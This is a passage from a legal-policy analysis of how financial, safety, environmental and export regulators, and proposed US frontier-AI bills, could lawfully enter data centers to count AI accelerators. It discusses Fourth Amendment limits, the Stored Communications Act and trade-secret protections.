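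The visit was the first formal examination of a cloud provider, according to *Fed hiring more staff to examine cloud providers*, and the Fed then recruited more people to examine companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The Fed was apparently still working out its policy in November 2019, when, according to Perkins Coie's *The Federal Reserve Is Considering Oversight of Data Storage TSPs*, it was considering whether to begin examining the companies that store banks' data.

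In August 2019, Representatives Nydia Velázquez and Katie Porter sought a firmer basis for oversight. They asked the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior regulators, to consider designating the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google as systemically important (Office of Rep. Velázquez, 2019). Designation would have put them under enhanced supervision by the Fed. All eight firms the council had designated by then handled payments, clearing or settlement.

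### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The European Union built the kind of system the two representatives had in mind. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets financial supervisors oversee important technology suppliers directly.

Banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts. The three European Supervisory Authorities, EU agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets, combine these registers to find the suppliers whose failure would do the most damage. They apply 11 criteria, including how many important firms depend on a supplier and how easily those firms could replace it. Their *Guide on oversight activities* (2025) explains that a supplier has six weeks to respond to the assessment before the agencies designate it as critical. A designated company from outside the EU must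 have a subsidiary there.

One of the three agencies then becomes the company's lead overseer. It assesses the company's risks each year with a joint examination team drawn partly from national regulators, and sends the company a plan. The overseer can begin with meetings and requests for information, move on to a formal investigation, and finally inspect. The European Union charges the companies fees that cover the full cost of oversight.

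The European Union's *Article 39 Inspections* (2022) lets the overseer enter any of the company's business premises, land or property, and seal premises or records for as long as the inspection requires. Inspectors may examine all systems, networks, devices and data that are used for or contribute to services to financial firms. They must carry a written authorization. The overseer must also issue a decision that specifies the inspection's starting date, subject and purpose, the possible penalties, and the company's right to go to the EU's Court of Justice. Article 39 does not require a judge's permission beforehand.

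The overseer must give reasonable notice, except in an emergency or if notice would make the inspection ineffective. A visit to look for dummy servers would fit the second exception very well. An overseer could presumably present the decision at the gate on the day it takes effect.

A company that refuses to admit inspectors faces a periodic penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day it refuses, for at most six months. For a company with revenue of €100 billion a year, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day, or about €500 million in total. But the overseer cannot impose the penalty until at least 30 days after the company received notice of the measure, by which time the inspection is no longer a surprise. National regulators may also require financial firms to end their contracts with the company. Losing those contracts could cost it far more, but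 the threat is less credible against the biggest suppliers because banks may need years to move their systems elsewhere.

The overseer has strong powers to inspect, but must rely on publicity and on the banks to get anything changed. It normally issues recommendations within three months of an inspection. These are confidential, and the company may decline to follow them. If the company cannot give a good reason, the overseer must publicly disclose the refusal. As a last resort, national regulators can require financial firms to stop using the service.

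### The companies designated in 2025

The three agencies published their first list on November 18, 2025 (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The 19 companies include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with Oracle and IBM. The law firm PwC Legal also names Equinix and InterXion among them, which rent out space in data centers.

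These last two most closely resemble the operator of the 1,000-rack site. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* describes Equinix's business as data centers and colocation, the industry's term for such rentals. The EU has therefore already put owners of shared buildings under a law that allows unannounced inspections, without first requiring them to have a license to open.

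By the end of 2025 the agencies had started setting up examination teams and had drafted plans for 2026, according to PwC Legal (2026), with the banking authority as lead overseer for all 19. They do not appear to have announced any on-site inspection under Article 39 by early December 2026. One could have happened without the public knowing, since overseers share their plans with the companies and keep their recommendations confidential.

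An overseer has less power outside the EU, where it may inspect a site only if the visit is necessary and directly related to services for EU financial firms, the company consents, and the local authority has been told and does not object. Amazon could therefore legally refuse EU inspectors entry to its buildings in Virginia, and the overseer would have to rely on the facts and documents it had.

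The EU agencies must also check that a foreign regulator's secrecy rules match their own before making a cooperation agreement with it. EIOPA, the insurance authority, lists only British regulators as having passed. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

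The list may soon include specialist AI developers. Officials at a DORA meeting in Paris on December 2, 2026, indicated that these companies could come under direct supervision as banks grow more dependent on them, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

### The United Kingdom

Britain took longer to designate any providers. According to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024), the Bank of England's financial policy committee had been monitoring the risk from cloud providers since 2018, and concluded in 2021 that direct oversight might be needed to contain it. In 2023 Parliament created a legal framework under which the Treasury designates "critical third parties", and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee them together.

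The first four designations took effect on July 13, 2026. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* lists them as Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and Oracle, each designated through a named subsidiary. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on November 17, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer, although Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* reports that a parliamentary committee urged the Treasury in January to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

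The regulators can demand information, assess a company's resilience, and make and enforce rules for it. They can also get a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert appointed by either the regulator or the company. The FCA Handbook's *CTPS 13.2 The FCA's power* (2025) extends this reporting power to other members of the company's group. An expert's report could be a useful substitute for a visit by officials who know more about banks than about data centers.

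The system is too new to judge, and the regulators have not settled who will pay for it. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) gives January 19, 2027, as the deadline for comments on how to recover the cost.

### Racks that do no work for a bank

All three systems give financial regulators access to technology companies to protect banks and other financial firms. The American statute covers the service a supplier performs for a bank. The EU's overseers have no authority over services to customers outside finance, and the British regulators oversee only the systemic services a company provides to the financial sector.

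Suppose one tenant at the 1,000-rack site keeps a bank's payment records on 50 racks, another trains AI models on 800, and a third stores video on the rest. An examiner could ask about the bank's 50 racks and about the power, cooling and guards they share with the other tenants, but would have no grounds to count accelerators in the AI company's cages. Even in the bank's racks, the examiner would want to know whether the service would survive a fire or a power cut, and might not care which chips were installed.

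If the AI company sold a chatbot to the bank, the examiner's authority would probably cover the machines that answered the bank's questions. Its authority over the machines that train the next model is less certain. Under DORA, an overseer could argue that training "contributes" to the service the bank receives, but that would stretch a law meant to keep financial firms running, and the wording of American law supports the argument even less.

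The 2019 visit also did not settle the Fourth Amendment question, because Amazon let the examiners in. No court appears to have decided whether the Fed could enter a cloud company's building without a warrant if the company refused. A bank accepts supervision when it takes a charter and deposit insurance, but a cloud company has usually agreed only to its customers' contracts. Bank regulators encourage banks to write examination rights into those contracts, and DORA requires such rights when a supplier supports an important function.

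These contracts work because cloud companies want the banks' business. An AI developer that runs its own data center and sells nothing to banks has no such contract, and a bank regulator would have nothing to threaten it with.

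## Entering the building and reading what is stored there

A warrant or a license condition may get inspectors through the gate of the 1,000-rack site, but it does not entitle them to read everything inside. Once in, they could do four things, each more intrusive than the last:

1. See the machines and count them.
2. Read the site's power and network logs.
3. Read records of which customer used which machines.
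4. Read customers' data, including model weights.

Counting affects the operator and the tenants but hardly affects customers. The agency needs a statute and an administrative warrant that covers both halls and cages, unless the operator and tenants consent or the exception for closely regulated industries applies.

### Power and network logs

An inspector could learn roughly what a tenant is doing from power and network logs, without opening the tenant's files. Power logs record how much electricity each rack or hall draws over time. A hall that runs near full power for two months is probably being used to train a large model, while one whose load rises by day and falls at night is more likely being used to answer users' questions. Network logs record which machines exchange data and how much, so they can indicate how many accelerators are working on one job.

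The operator usually keeps these logs and can object to handing them over. If the inspectors want to read them on site, their warrant should list the logs. Otherwise the agency can send an administrative subpoena, and the operator gets precompliance review.

A tenant's own objection is weaker, and the best authority for it concerns homes. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit held that a city utility conducted a search when it recorded households' electricity use every 15 minutes, because the readings revealed what people did indoors. But the court upheld the search as reasonable, partly because the city was not looking for evidence of crime. A regulator reading a data center's meters could make the same argument, and its readings would not reveal what people do at home.

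Reading stored network logs is also different from attaching a device that captures live traffic. Federal wiretap and pen register laws restrict live capture, and a general power to inspect would not override them.

### The third-party doctrine and *Carpenter*

An operator's billing system typically records which customer used which machines and for how long. If an agency demands those records, the third-party doctrine may defeat a customer's objection. Under that doctrine, people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied this rule to a bank customer's checks and deposit slips in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to the numbers a telephone subscriber dialed in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979).

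The Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of robberies at Radio Shack stores had used a court order, but no warrant, to obtain a suspect's cell-site records. These showed roughly where his phone had been, with an average of 101 location points a day. The Court held, by five to four, that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that they revealed far more about a person's life than bank slips do, and that phone users do not really choose to share them, since phones create the records automatically and people can hardly manage without a phone. As the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) points out, the Court called its decision narrow and did not abolish the doctrine.

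### *Chatrie v. United States*

On May 20, 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, so they got a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify phones that were near a particular place at a particular time. Google's Location History service recorded a user's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters.

Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. The officers picked nine of them and received two hours of their movements, including those outside that radius. They then asked for the names of three users, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

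On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six to three in *Chatrie v. United States* that the police conducted a search when they obtained Chatrie's location data from Google. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. Kagan answered that two hours can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that the Fourth Amendment does not begin to apply only when an intrusion "goes too far".

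The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn Location History on. But Google repeatedly prompted people to do so, and warned some that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Kagan wrote that nearly everything on a smartphone requires such a choice, and that people do not give up their privacy by using a phone in the ordinary way.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have asked instead whether the location history counted as Chatrie's own "papers" or "effects" under the Fourth Amendment. He concluded that it did, even though Google held it, as NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, would have applied the third-party doctrine.

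The Court sent the case back to the court of appeals to decide whether the geofence warrant was valid and, if it was not, whether prosecutors may still use the evidence because the police relied on the warrant in good faith.

### Whether *Chatrie* covers records of computing use

A data center customer can use *Chatrie* to argue that its usage records are protected. The cell-site records in *Carpenter* were also business records that the phone companies kept for their own purposes, and the Court protected them. An agency therefore cannot win just by showing that the operator created the usage records for billing. According to NC Criminal Law, *Chatrie* casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information in general.

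That reading may go too far, because both decisions concern where people go. A record that a company rented 800 racks for 90 days may be commercially sensitive, but it does not show where anyone slept or which doctor they saw. The company also chose its supplier and signed a contract, which looks more like voluntary sharing than carrying a phone does. Finally, the U.S. Supreme Court treated Location History as deserving even more protection than cell-site data because people use it as a personal journal, much like their emails and photographs. Customers do not think of an operator's billing records that way.

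A company that rents machines would therefore probably lose if it claimed a Fourth Amendment right in the operator's usage records. An individual might have a stronger claim if the records showed what that person had asked a chatbot. The Congressional Research Service found in May 2026 that federal courts did not appear to have decided whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in chatbot histories.

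The operator can object to a demand for its own records regardless of its customers' rights, as the hotels did in *Patel*. But some operators will have little reason to fight for a customer, especially if the same agency approves their next purchase of chips.

### The Stored Communications Act

Congress has given customers some of the protection that the third-party doctrine denies them. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers companies that offer messaging or remote computing services to the public, including cloud providers. Section 2702 of title 18 forbids these companies to volunteer customer records to the government, with exceptions such as emergencies and customer consent. Section 2703 sets out what officials need to compel disclosure.

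An agency with a statutory power to issue subpoenas can require a provider to hand over a customer's name, address, means of payment, types of service used, and the times and lengths of sessions. To get more detailed records without consent, officials generally need a warrant under the rules of criminal procedure, or a court order based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to "an ongoing criminal investigation".

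An administrative warrant meets neither requirement, so inspectors with one for the building probably could not make a cloud provider show them detailed usage records. Congress would have to amend the Act or write an exception into the inspection statute.

The Act does not protect everyone in the building. An operator that only rents out floor space and power probably does not provide computing to the public, so the Act would not cover its access logs or electricity bills. The tenant that trains AI models on its own 800 racks has no customer for that work. If it also sells the public access to its models, the Act might cover its records of those users, but courts have not settled how a 1986 statute applies to AI services.

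### Customers' data and model weights

Stored files have the strongest protection. An AI company that keeps its weights on its own machines in a locked cage has not given them to anyone, so the third-party doctrine does not apply. Cloud customers can cite *Chatrie*, where the majority assumed that people reasonably regard documents on Google's servers as their own. Even the exception for closely regulated industries fits poorly, because in all four recognized industries inspectors examined the owner's premises, stock and business records, not its customers' private files.

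An agency that wanted to read model weights or training data should expect to need a warrant that identifies particular files and explains why less intrusive checks would not be enough. To read a cloud customer's files, it should plan on getting a criminal warrant. The Stored Communications Act still allows officials to get some stored content with a subpoena and notice to the customer, but in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) the Sixth Circuit held that the government needs a warrant to read a person's email.

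Encryption strengthens the customer's claim to privacy. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let cloud customers encrypt their data and keep the keys. They also sell "confidential computing", which hides data from the cloud company even while its chips are processing it. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*) that customers who use these tools have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their data. On this view, routine measurements, such as how much computing a customer bought, probably remain unprotected.

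The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a reasonable expectation of privacy, because it resembles writing in a code or a foreign language. The Fourth Amendment, he reasoned, has never stopped the government from deciphering what it lawfully holds. Lu draws on other scholars who reply that a modern key cannot be guessed, so encryption is more like a lock. *Chatrie*, which came out several months after Lu's article, supports Lu's conclusion about stored files without relying on encryption.

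The government could not easily avoid the problem by making cloud companies do the reading. Courts treat a private company as the government's agent if it searches mainly to help the government. In cases about child abuse images, several appeals courts have held that providers who scan files voluntarily are not agents, even though the law requires them to report what they find. Lu infers that Congress could safely require cloud companies to report large training runs they already know about. Requiring them to search customers' data would be much riskier.

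Lu also argues that forcing a company to write decryption software would violate the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. This argument is weaker, because courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI over unlocking an iPhone ended before the courts resolved the issue.

### Data that the agency does not need

*Curing Administrative Search Decay* (Hans, 2018) makes a related complaint about regulators in general. Inspection law developed around buildings and paper ledgers, but companies such as Uber and Airbnb hold detailed records of what millions of people do. When a regulator demands those records, usually only the company can challenge the demand. A California statute, for example, lets the state's utilities commission inspect a passenger carrier's accounts and documents "at any time", with no meaningful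 limit on what it may collect.

Hans's best example is New York's taxi regulator, which proposed collecting pickup and drop-off locations to stop drivers from working while exhausted. The length and timing of each trip would have been enough. Collecting the locations put passengers' privacy at risk. In 2014, the same agency had released trip records that it thought were anonymous, and outsiders used them to trace celebrities' journeys.

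Hans proposes reviving the limits in *Camara* and adding narrow tailoring, a requirement that the information an agency collects closely match its stated purpose. Hans wrongly describes *Camara* as allowing inspections without a warrant, but the proposal does not depend on that. No court appears to have adopted narrow tailoring as a general test for inspections. It is still a sensible rule for drafting a statute, and it is easier to apply than a test that asks judges to find the least intrusive method.

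An inspection limited to hardware avoids nearly all of these objections. Nobody has to decrypt anything or make the cloud company search its customers' files on the government's behalf. The agency needs only serial numbers to check the register. Usage logs, like the taxi passengers' destinations, would interest the agency but are unnecessary for its purpose.

Some of Hans's concerns would remain. If the statute allowed inspectors to examine "equipment and records" without specifying which, a count could gradually turn into a review of logs. The register would also attract thieves and foreign spies, because it would list where the country's most valuable chips are. Hans cites the breach at the federal personnel office, in which hackers stole information on more than 20 million people, as a reason for agencies to collect less.

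Collecting less has a cost, as Lu concedes: the information that raises the fewest privacy problems may tell regulators little about actual danger.

### What a visitor could learn

Even an inspector who touches nothing may learn trade secrets. The rack spacing and pipework show how the company removes heat. The cabling between racks shows how the company links thousands of accelerators into one system, one of the harder problems in building a large cluster. Empty racks and stacked crates show how fast the company is expanding.

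*E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. Christopher* (1970) concerned this kind of information. Photographers working for an undisclosed client flew over an unfinished DuPont plant in Texas whose layout could have revealed a secret process for making methanol. The Fifth Circuit held that taking the pictures was an improper way to obtain a trade secret, even though nobody had trespassed. In *Dow*, the Supreme Court later declined to use this sort of law to define a government search, because the EPA was not competing with the company it photographed.

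A company therefore usually can't keep inspectors out to protect its secrets, but the law limits what the government may do with what they learn. Under the Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, a federal employee who discloses a company's secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must be fired. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

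These protections have gaps. The Trade Secrets Act does not cover most outside contractors, so a law that relied on accredited auditors would need its own penalty for disclosure. The Act also permits any disclosure that another law authorizes, including a law Congress passes later. Managed access, which hides sensitive things during the visit, would reduce how much anyone has to keep secret.

If the government discloses a secret, the owner may be entitled to payment. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a chemical company had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it submitted to the EPA to register its pesticides. Congress then let the EPA publish much of the data and use it to assess competitors' products.

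The Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Whether disclosure was a taking depended largely on what the law had promised when the company submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for material marked as a trade secret, so disclosing that material would be a taking. The company had no claim for data submitted after 1978, because it knew that the EPA might disclose the data and submitted it anyway in return for registration. It also had no claim for data submitted before 1972, because it had received no promise of confidentiality. Where there was a taking, the company could seek compensation but could not block the disclosure.

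An inspector who sees a cooling system and tells no one about it has not destroyed the trade secret, so the visit alone would not be a taking under *Monsanto*. Publishing photographs of it might be, especially if the inspection law had promised confidentiality. Congress could try to avoid paying compensation by warning companies that the government might share what inspectors learn, but the warning in *Monsanto* worked because the company received a valuable registration in exchange. In 2002 the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to submit ingredient lists, allowed the state to publish them, and gave the companies no comparable benefit. A compute registry that gave companies nothing in return would have the same weakness.

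### Things an inspector happens to notice

Suppose an inspector counting accelerators sees a pallet of new ones labeled for shipment to a country to which the United States restricts chip exports. The pallet has nothing to do with the count. Under the plain-view rule, officials may seize an item without a further warrant if they are lawfully in the place where they see it, can lawfully reach it, and can tell immediately that it is evidence of a crime. Since *Horton v. California* (1990), it has not mattered whether they expected to find it.

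The pallet would probably fail the last condition, because the shipper may have an export license. The inspector could copy the labels and pass the information to export enforcement agents, who might use it to get a criminal warrant. Opening a box to check would be a new search, which under *Hicks* would require probable cause, not just suspicion.

*Michigan v. Clifford* (1984) concerned arson investigators at a burned house in Detroit. Four justices wrote that officials may use evidence of crime they come across during a valid administrative search, but may not widen the search because of it until a judge has found probable cause. The inspector at the data center could therefore finish counting the 60 racks but could not start looking for more pallets.

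The rule is harder to apply on a screen, where looking for one record can expose others. In *United States v. Comprehensive Drug Testing* (2010), federal agents had a warrant for the drug-test records of ten baseball players and took a computer directory that included results for hundreds of other people. The government argued that those results had been in plain view, but the Ninth Circuit upheld orders to return them. An inspector who opens a site's usage logs to look up one tenant would similarly see information about all the others. Reading serial numbers in an aisle exposes very little that could lead to this kind of dispute.

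## Which US laws allow entry to a data center now, and which bills would

An agency has only the inspection powers that a statute gives it, so it needs statutory authority even to count serial numbers. No federal statute appears to let officials enter a private data center specifically to count accelerators. Several laws let officials in for other purposes, such as checking for fire hazards or air pollution, and bank regulators can examine cloud services under the Bank Service Company Act. Congress is considering several AI bills, mostly about access to models and company records.

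### Workplace safety and fire inspectors

A data center is a workplace, so OSHA can inspect it. Under 29 U.S.C. 657, an inspector who shows credentials may enter any place where employees work, at reasonable times, examine the equipment and question workers in private. At the 1,000-rack site, an inspector might check how electricians work on live equipment or how loud the cooling fans are. In some states, including Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, a state agency does these inspections instead.

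OSHA usually inspects without advance notice. Giving notice without permission is a crime punishable by up to six months in jail. OSHA's rules allow notice in a few situations, such as when the company has to make special preparations, and then normally no more than 24 hours beforehand. If the company refuses entry, *Barlow's* requires OSHA to get a warrant.

Fire inspectors work under state and local codes, many of which follow the International Fire Code. This model code lets a fire official enter a building at reasonable times to look for hazards, after showing credentials and asking to come in. In a data center, the hazards include large banks of batteries and tanks of diesel for the backup generators. Inspectors may also need to see every hall and cage to check the sprinklers and exits, so they probably have a better reason than any other official to walk through the whole building.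 If they are refused entry, they too need a warrant, under *See*.

Neither inspector may use the visit to check a compute registry. *Wilson v. Layne* (1999) suggests that it would also be unlawful for a registry agency to send its own staff along with the fire inspector. In that case the Supreme Court held that police violated the Fourth Amendment when they brought a reporter and a photographer into a home while serving an arrest warrant, because the journalists were not there to help with the arrest. A business has less privacy than a home, but an official who came only to count chips would likewise not be helping with the fire inspection. Fire inspectors could still report something odd that they noticed during their own work, such as a hall missing from the site's plans.

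### Air pollution inspectors

Large data centers keep diesel generators for power cuts, and some burn gas to power the whole site. That brings them under section 114 of the Clean Air Act, 42 U.S.C. 7414, which gives the EPA "a right of entry to, upon, or through any premises" of a company that operates a source of air pollution. Officials must show credentials, and may then copy required records, inspect monitoring equipment and sample emissions.

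The section also protects surprise inspections in a way that a registry law could copy. The EPA must tell a state's air agency before entering a site to check a standard that the state adopted, but the state may not use that notice to warn the company.

It is less clear whether the EPA may send contractors. In the early 1980s the Stauffer Chemical Company turned away private contractors who had come with EPA staff. Two federal appeals courts held that contractors were not the EPA's "authorized representatives", while a third let contractors into another company's smelter. The Supreme Court ruled for Stauffer in 1984 only because the government had already lost the same issue against Stauffer, so it left the disagreement unresolved. Some proposals for chip inspections rely on accredited auditors, and a statute would need to name such auditors explicitly to avoid the same dispute.

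The best-known dispute over a data center's emissions concerns xAI, an AI company now part of SpaceX. It powered its first large site in Memphis, Tennessee, partly with portable gas turbines. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, published aerial photographs showing 35 turbines there. The mayor said only 15 were running, but thermal images the group released soon afterwards showed heat coming from 33. The county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines that July.

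The group is private, so the Fourth Amendment did not restrict it, and nobody had to decide whether a thermal image of an industrial site is a search. Regulators may use evidence that a private party gathers independently, and images like these could support an application for a warrant. Inspectors on site could also read the fuel records, which show roughly how much electricity the turbines generated.

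A site with enough turbines also needs a federal operating permit for its air pollution, and EPA rules require such permits to include a condition allowing inspectors to enter. Some data center operators may therefore already hold a permit with this condition. But that condition covers the turbines and their records, and gives inspectors no reason to open a server cage.

### Export control officers

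The Commerce Department's export control agency, BIS, is interested in the accelerators themselves, unlike the EPA. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. 4820) lets the department subpoena records and witnesses, obtain and inspect the books of anyone subject to the Act, and inspect, search or seize controlled items. The department can also carry out post-shipment verifications, which are visits to check that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be.

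These powers cover records and items, and the section has no general right of entry like the one in the Clean Air Act. BIS could argue that a power to inspect an item implies a power to go where the item is, and that advanced accelerators anywhere in the United States are subject to export rules. Both arguments have some merit. But Congress granted the powers for enforcing export controls, and a routine count at a domestic site that has exported nothing is hard to describe as export enforcement. *Colonnade* also weighs against the first argument, because the Supreme Court refused there to infer a power of forced entry from a statute that only authorized inspections.

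In an investigation into diverted chips, BIS would have more success with a subpoena for purchase invoices and inventory lists. If the company refused, the government could ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct industry for national defense, contains the closest thing in existing law to a general power to inspect data centers. Under 50 U.S.C. 4555, the president may obtain information and reports from any person and carry out "inspection of the books, records, and other writings, premises or property" of that person, as needed to administer or enforce the Act.

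The section expressly covers studies of whether the country's industrial base can support its defense. A one-time count of accelerators to find out how much computing the military could use in a war would fit that purpose fairly well, and much better than a permanent program to check whether AI companies obey safety rules.

The president must also issue regulations that allow an inquiry only after a competent authority has defined its scope and purpose, and only if no government agency already holds adequate data. Companies can ask the government to keep what they hand over confidential. Willful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. If someone defies a subpoena, a court may order that person to testify or produce documents, but the section does not mention orders to open a building.

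The main obstacle is the Fourth Amendment. Like OSHA's statute, the section covers practically every business in the country, so the warrant exception for closely regulated industries is unlikely to apply. An operator could refuse entry until inspectors obtained a warrant.

President Biden relied on the Act in Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023. The order told the Commerce Department to require companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report their training activities, how they protected model weights, and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired or held a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power, which in effect started a compute registry.

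BIS proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly. Critics objected that a law about defense production was a poor basis for overseeing commercial software. Neither the order nor the proposed rule used the law's power to inspect premises, which would have been harder to justify. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the rule never took effect.

The revocation did not change the statute, but most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which it does every few years. The 2018 renewal ran until September 30, 2025. The information power lasts while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", so on that wording it remains available until at least September 30, 2027. Any later renewal would extend that date.

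A company could reply that the expiry clause ends the whole title containing the information power, except for a few listed sections, and that the section granting this power is not listed. That reading is weaker because it would leave the two extra years with no effect. Even so, an inspection has to help administer or enforce the Act. If the rest of the Act had lapsed, there would be little left to administer, and a new survey of data centers would be difficult to justify.

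### Access by agreement

The government can avoid many of these problems by offering something in return for access. In 2024 the Commerce Department opened its validated end-user program to data centers abroad. An approved company can receive controlled chips without a separate export license for each shipment. To qualify, a company must agree to on-site reviews by US officials.

As a result, American officials may have a stronger right to count chips in an approved data center in Malaysia than in one in Virginia, because the Virginia operator does not need export approval.

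The government could also secure access through leases on federal land. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for private AI data centers. Commercial landlords routinely reserve a right to enter, and the government could do the same, with a clause that lets it count accelerators on 24 hours' notice. A developer that disliked the clause could build elsewhere. The government would have to add the clause before signing the lease and require the developer to put the same clause in its agreements with tenants.

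Some AI companies have let outsiders in without being legally required to. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

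These arrangements rest on contracts, so nobody needs a warrant, and the public has no right to insist that they continue. They also extend only as far as the company's own rights. An AI company that rents its machines can show an evaluator its models and internal records, but it cannot let the evaluator into its cloud provider's data center.

### The 2026 executive order and the use of export controls

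The executive branch has gained considerable influence over AI companies without a new inspection law. In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which invites AI companies to submit advanced models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

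Events that month made it look less voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

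All of this concerns models, but a government that can delay a model's release could also ask to see a data center, and few companies would refuse. Consent to a search must be voluntary, so a court might later have to decide whether the company had really consented. The company would also have fewer ways to challenge the pressure itself, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which businesses ask courts to overturn agency actions. It could still bring a constitutional claim, but it may not want to spend months on one while a product waits for release.

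### Three bills on frontier AI

Hashim and colleagues compare three bills, none of them enacted, that would write this oversight into law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

The SAFE AI Act is still a draft. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19, 2026, and Targeted News Service reports that the draft text was released on December 2. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Of the three bills, it comes closest to the way bank examiners and nuclear inspectors are permanently stationed on site.

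But an evaluator can test models from the developer's offices and may never need to see a server. Hashim and colleagues mention no power to enter data centers in their account of the draft. In their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise strong government oversight with due process, civil penalties and emergency powers, but they don't mention data center visits either.

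One part of the draft would create a need for such visits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, could limit how fast the capabilities of a company's models grow, or the "inputs" to developing them. Computing power is one of the main inputs. If the center limited how many accelerators a company could use for training, it would have to find out how many the company had, which it could not learn by testing models. An inspection clause covering the developer's own sites and those it rents would let the center check. There may be time to add one, since Beyer has asked for comments and most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

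Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and it relies on independent verification organizations (private bodies that assess AI developers) instead of government testers. The license would cover the model, not the data center where the company trained it. Licensing would help the government argue that AI development is closely regulated, but it might not help it argue the same about leasing data center space.

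LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925, with Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan among six sponsors, and records its referral to committee on July 23. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards and, unlike the July version, would leave stronger state laws in place.

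The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would require a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year and give that auditor access to "all materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for the audit. To protect its secrets, the developer could restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read material on its premises.

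The clause mentions premises so that the developer can keep sensitive documents in its own building, much as Amazon did when it had the Fed's examiners read files on Amazon's laptops. It gives nobody a general right to enter. An auditor could argue that "systems" includes hardware, and would have a decent case when checking how the company protects its model weights. The developer's safety framework must cover that protection, which includes physical barriers such as locked cages. But the duty falls on the developer, so the clause would not by itself let an auditor into a data center that someone else runs.

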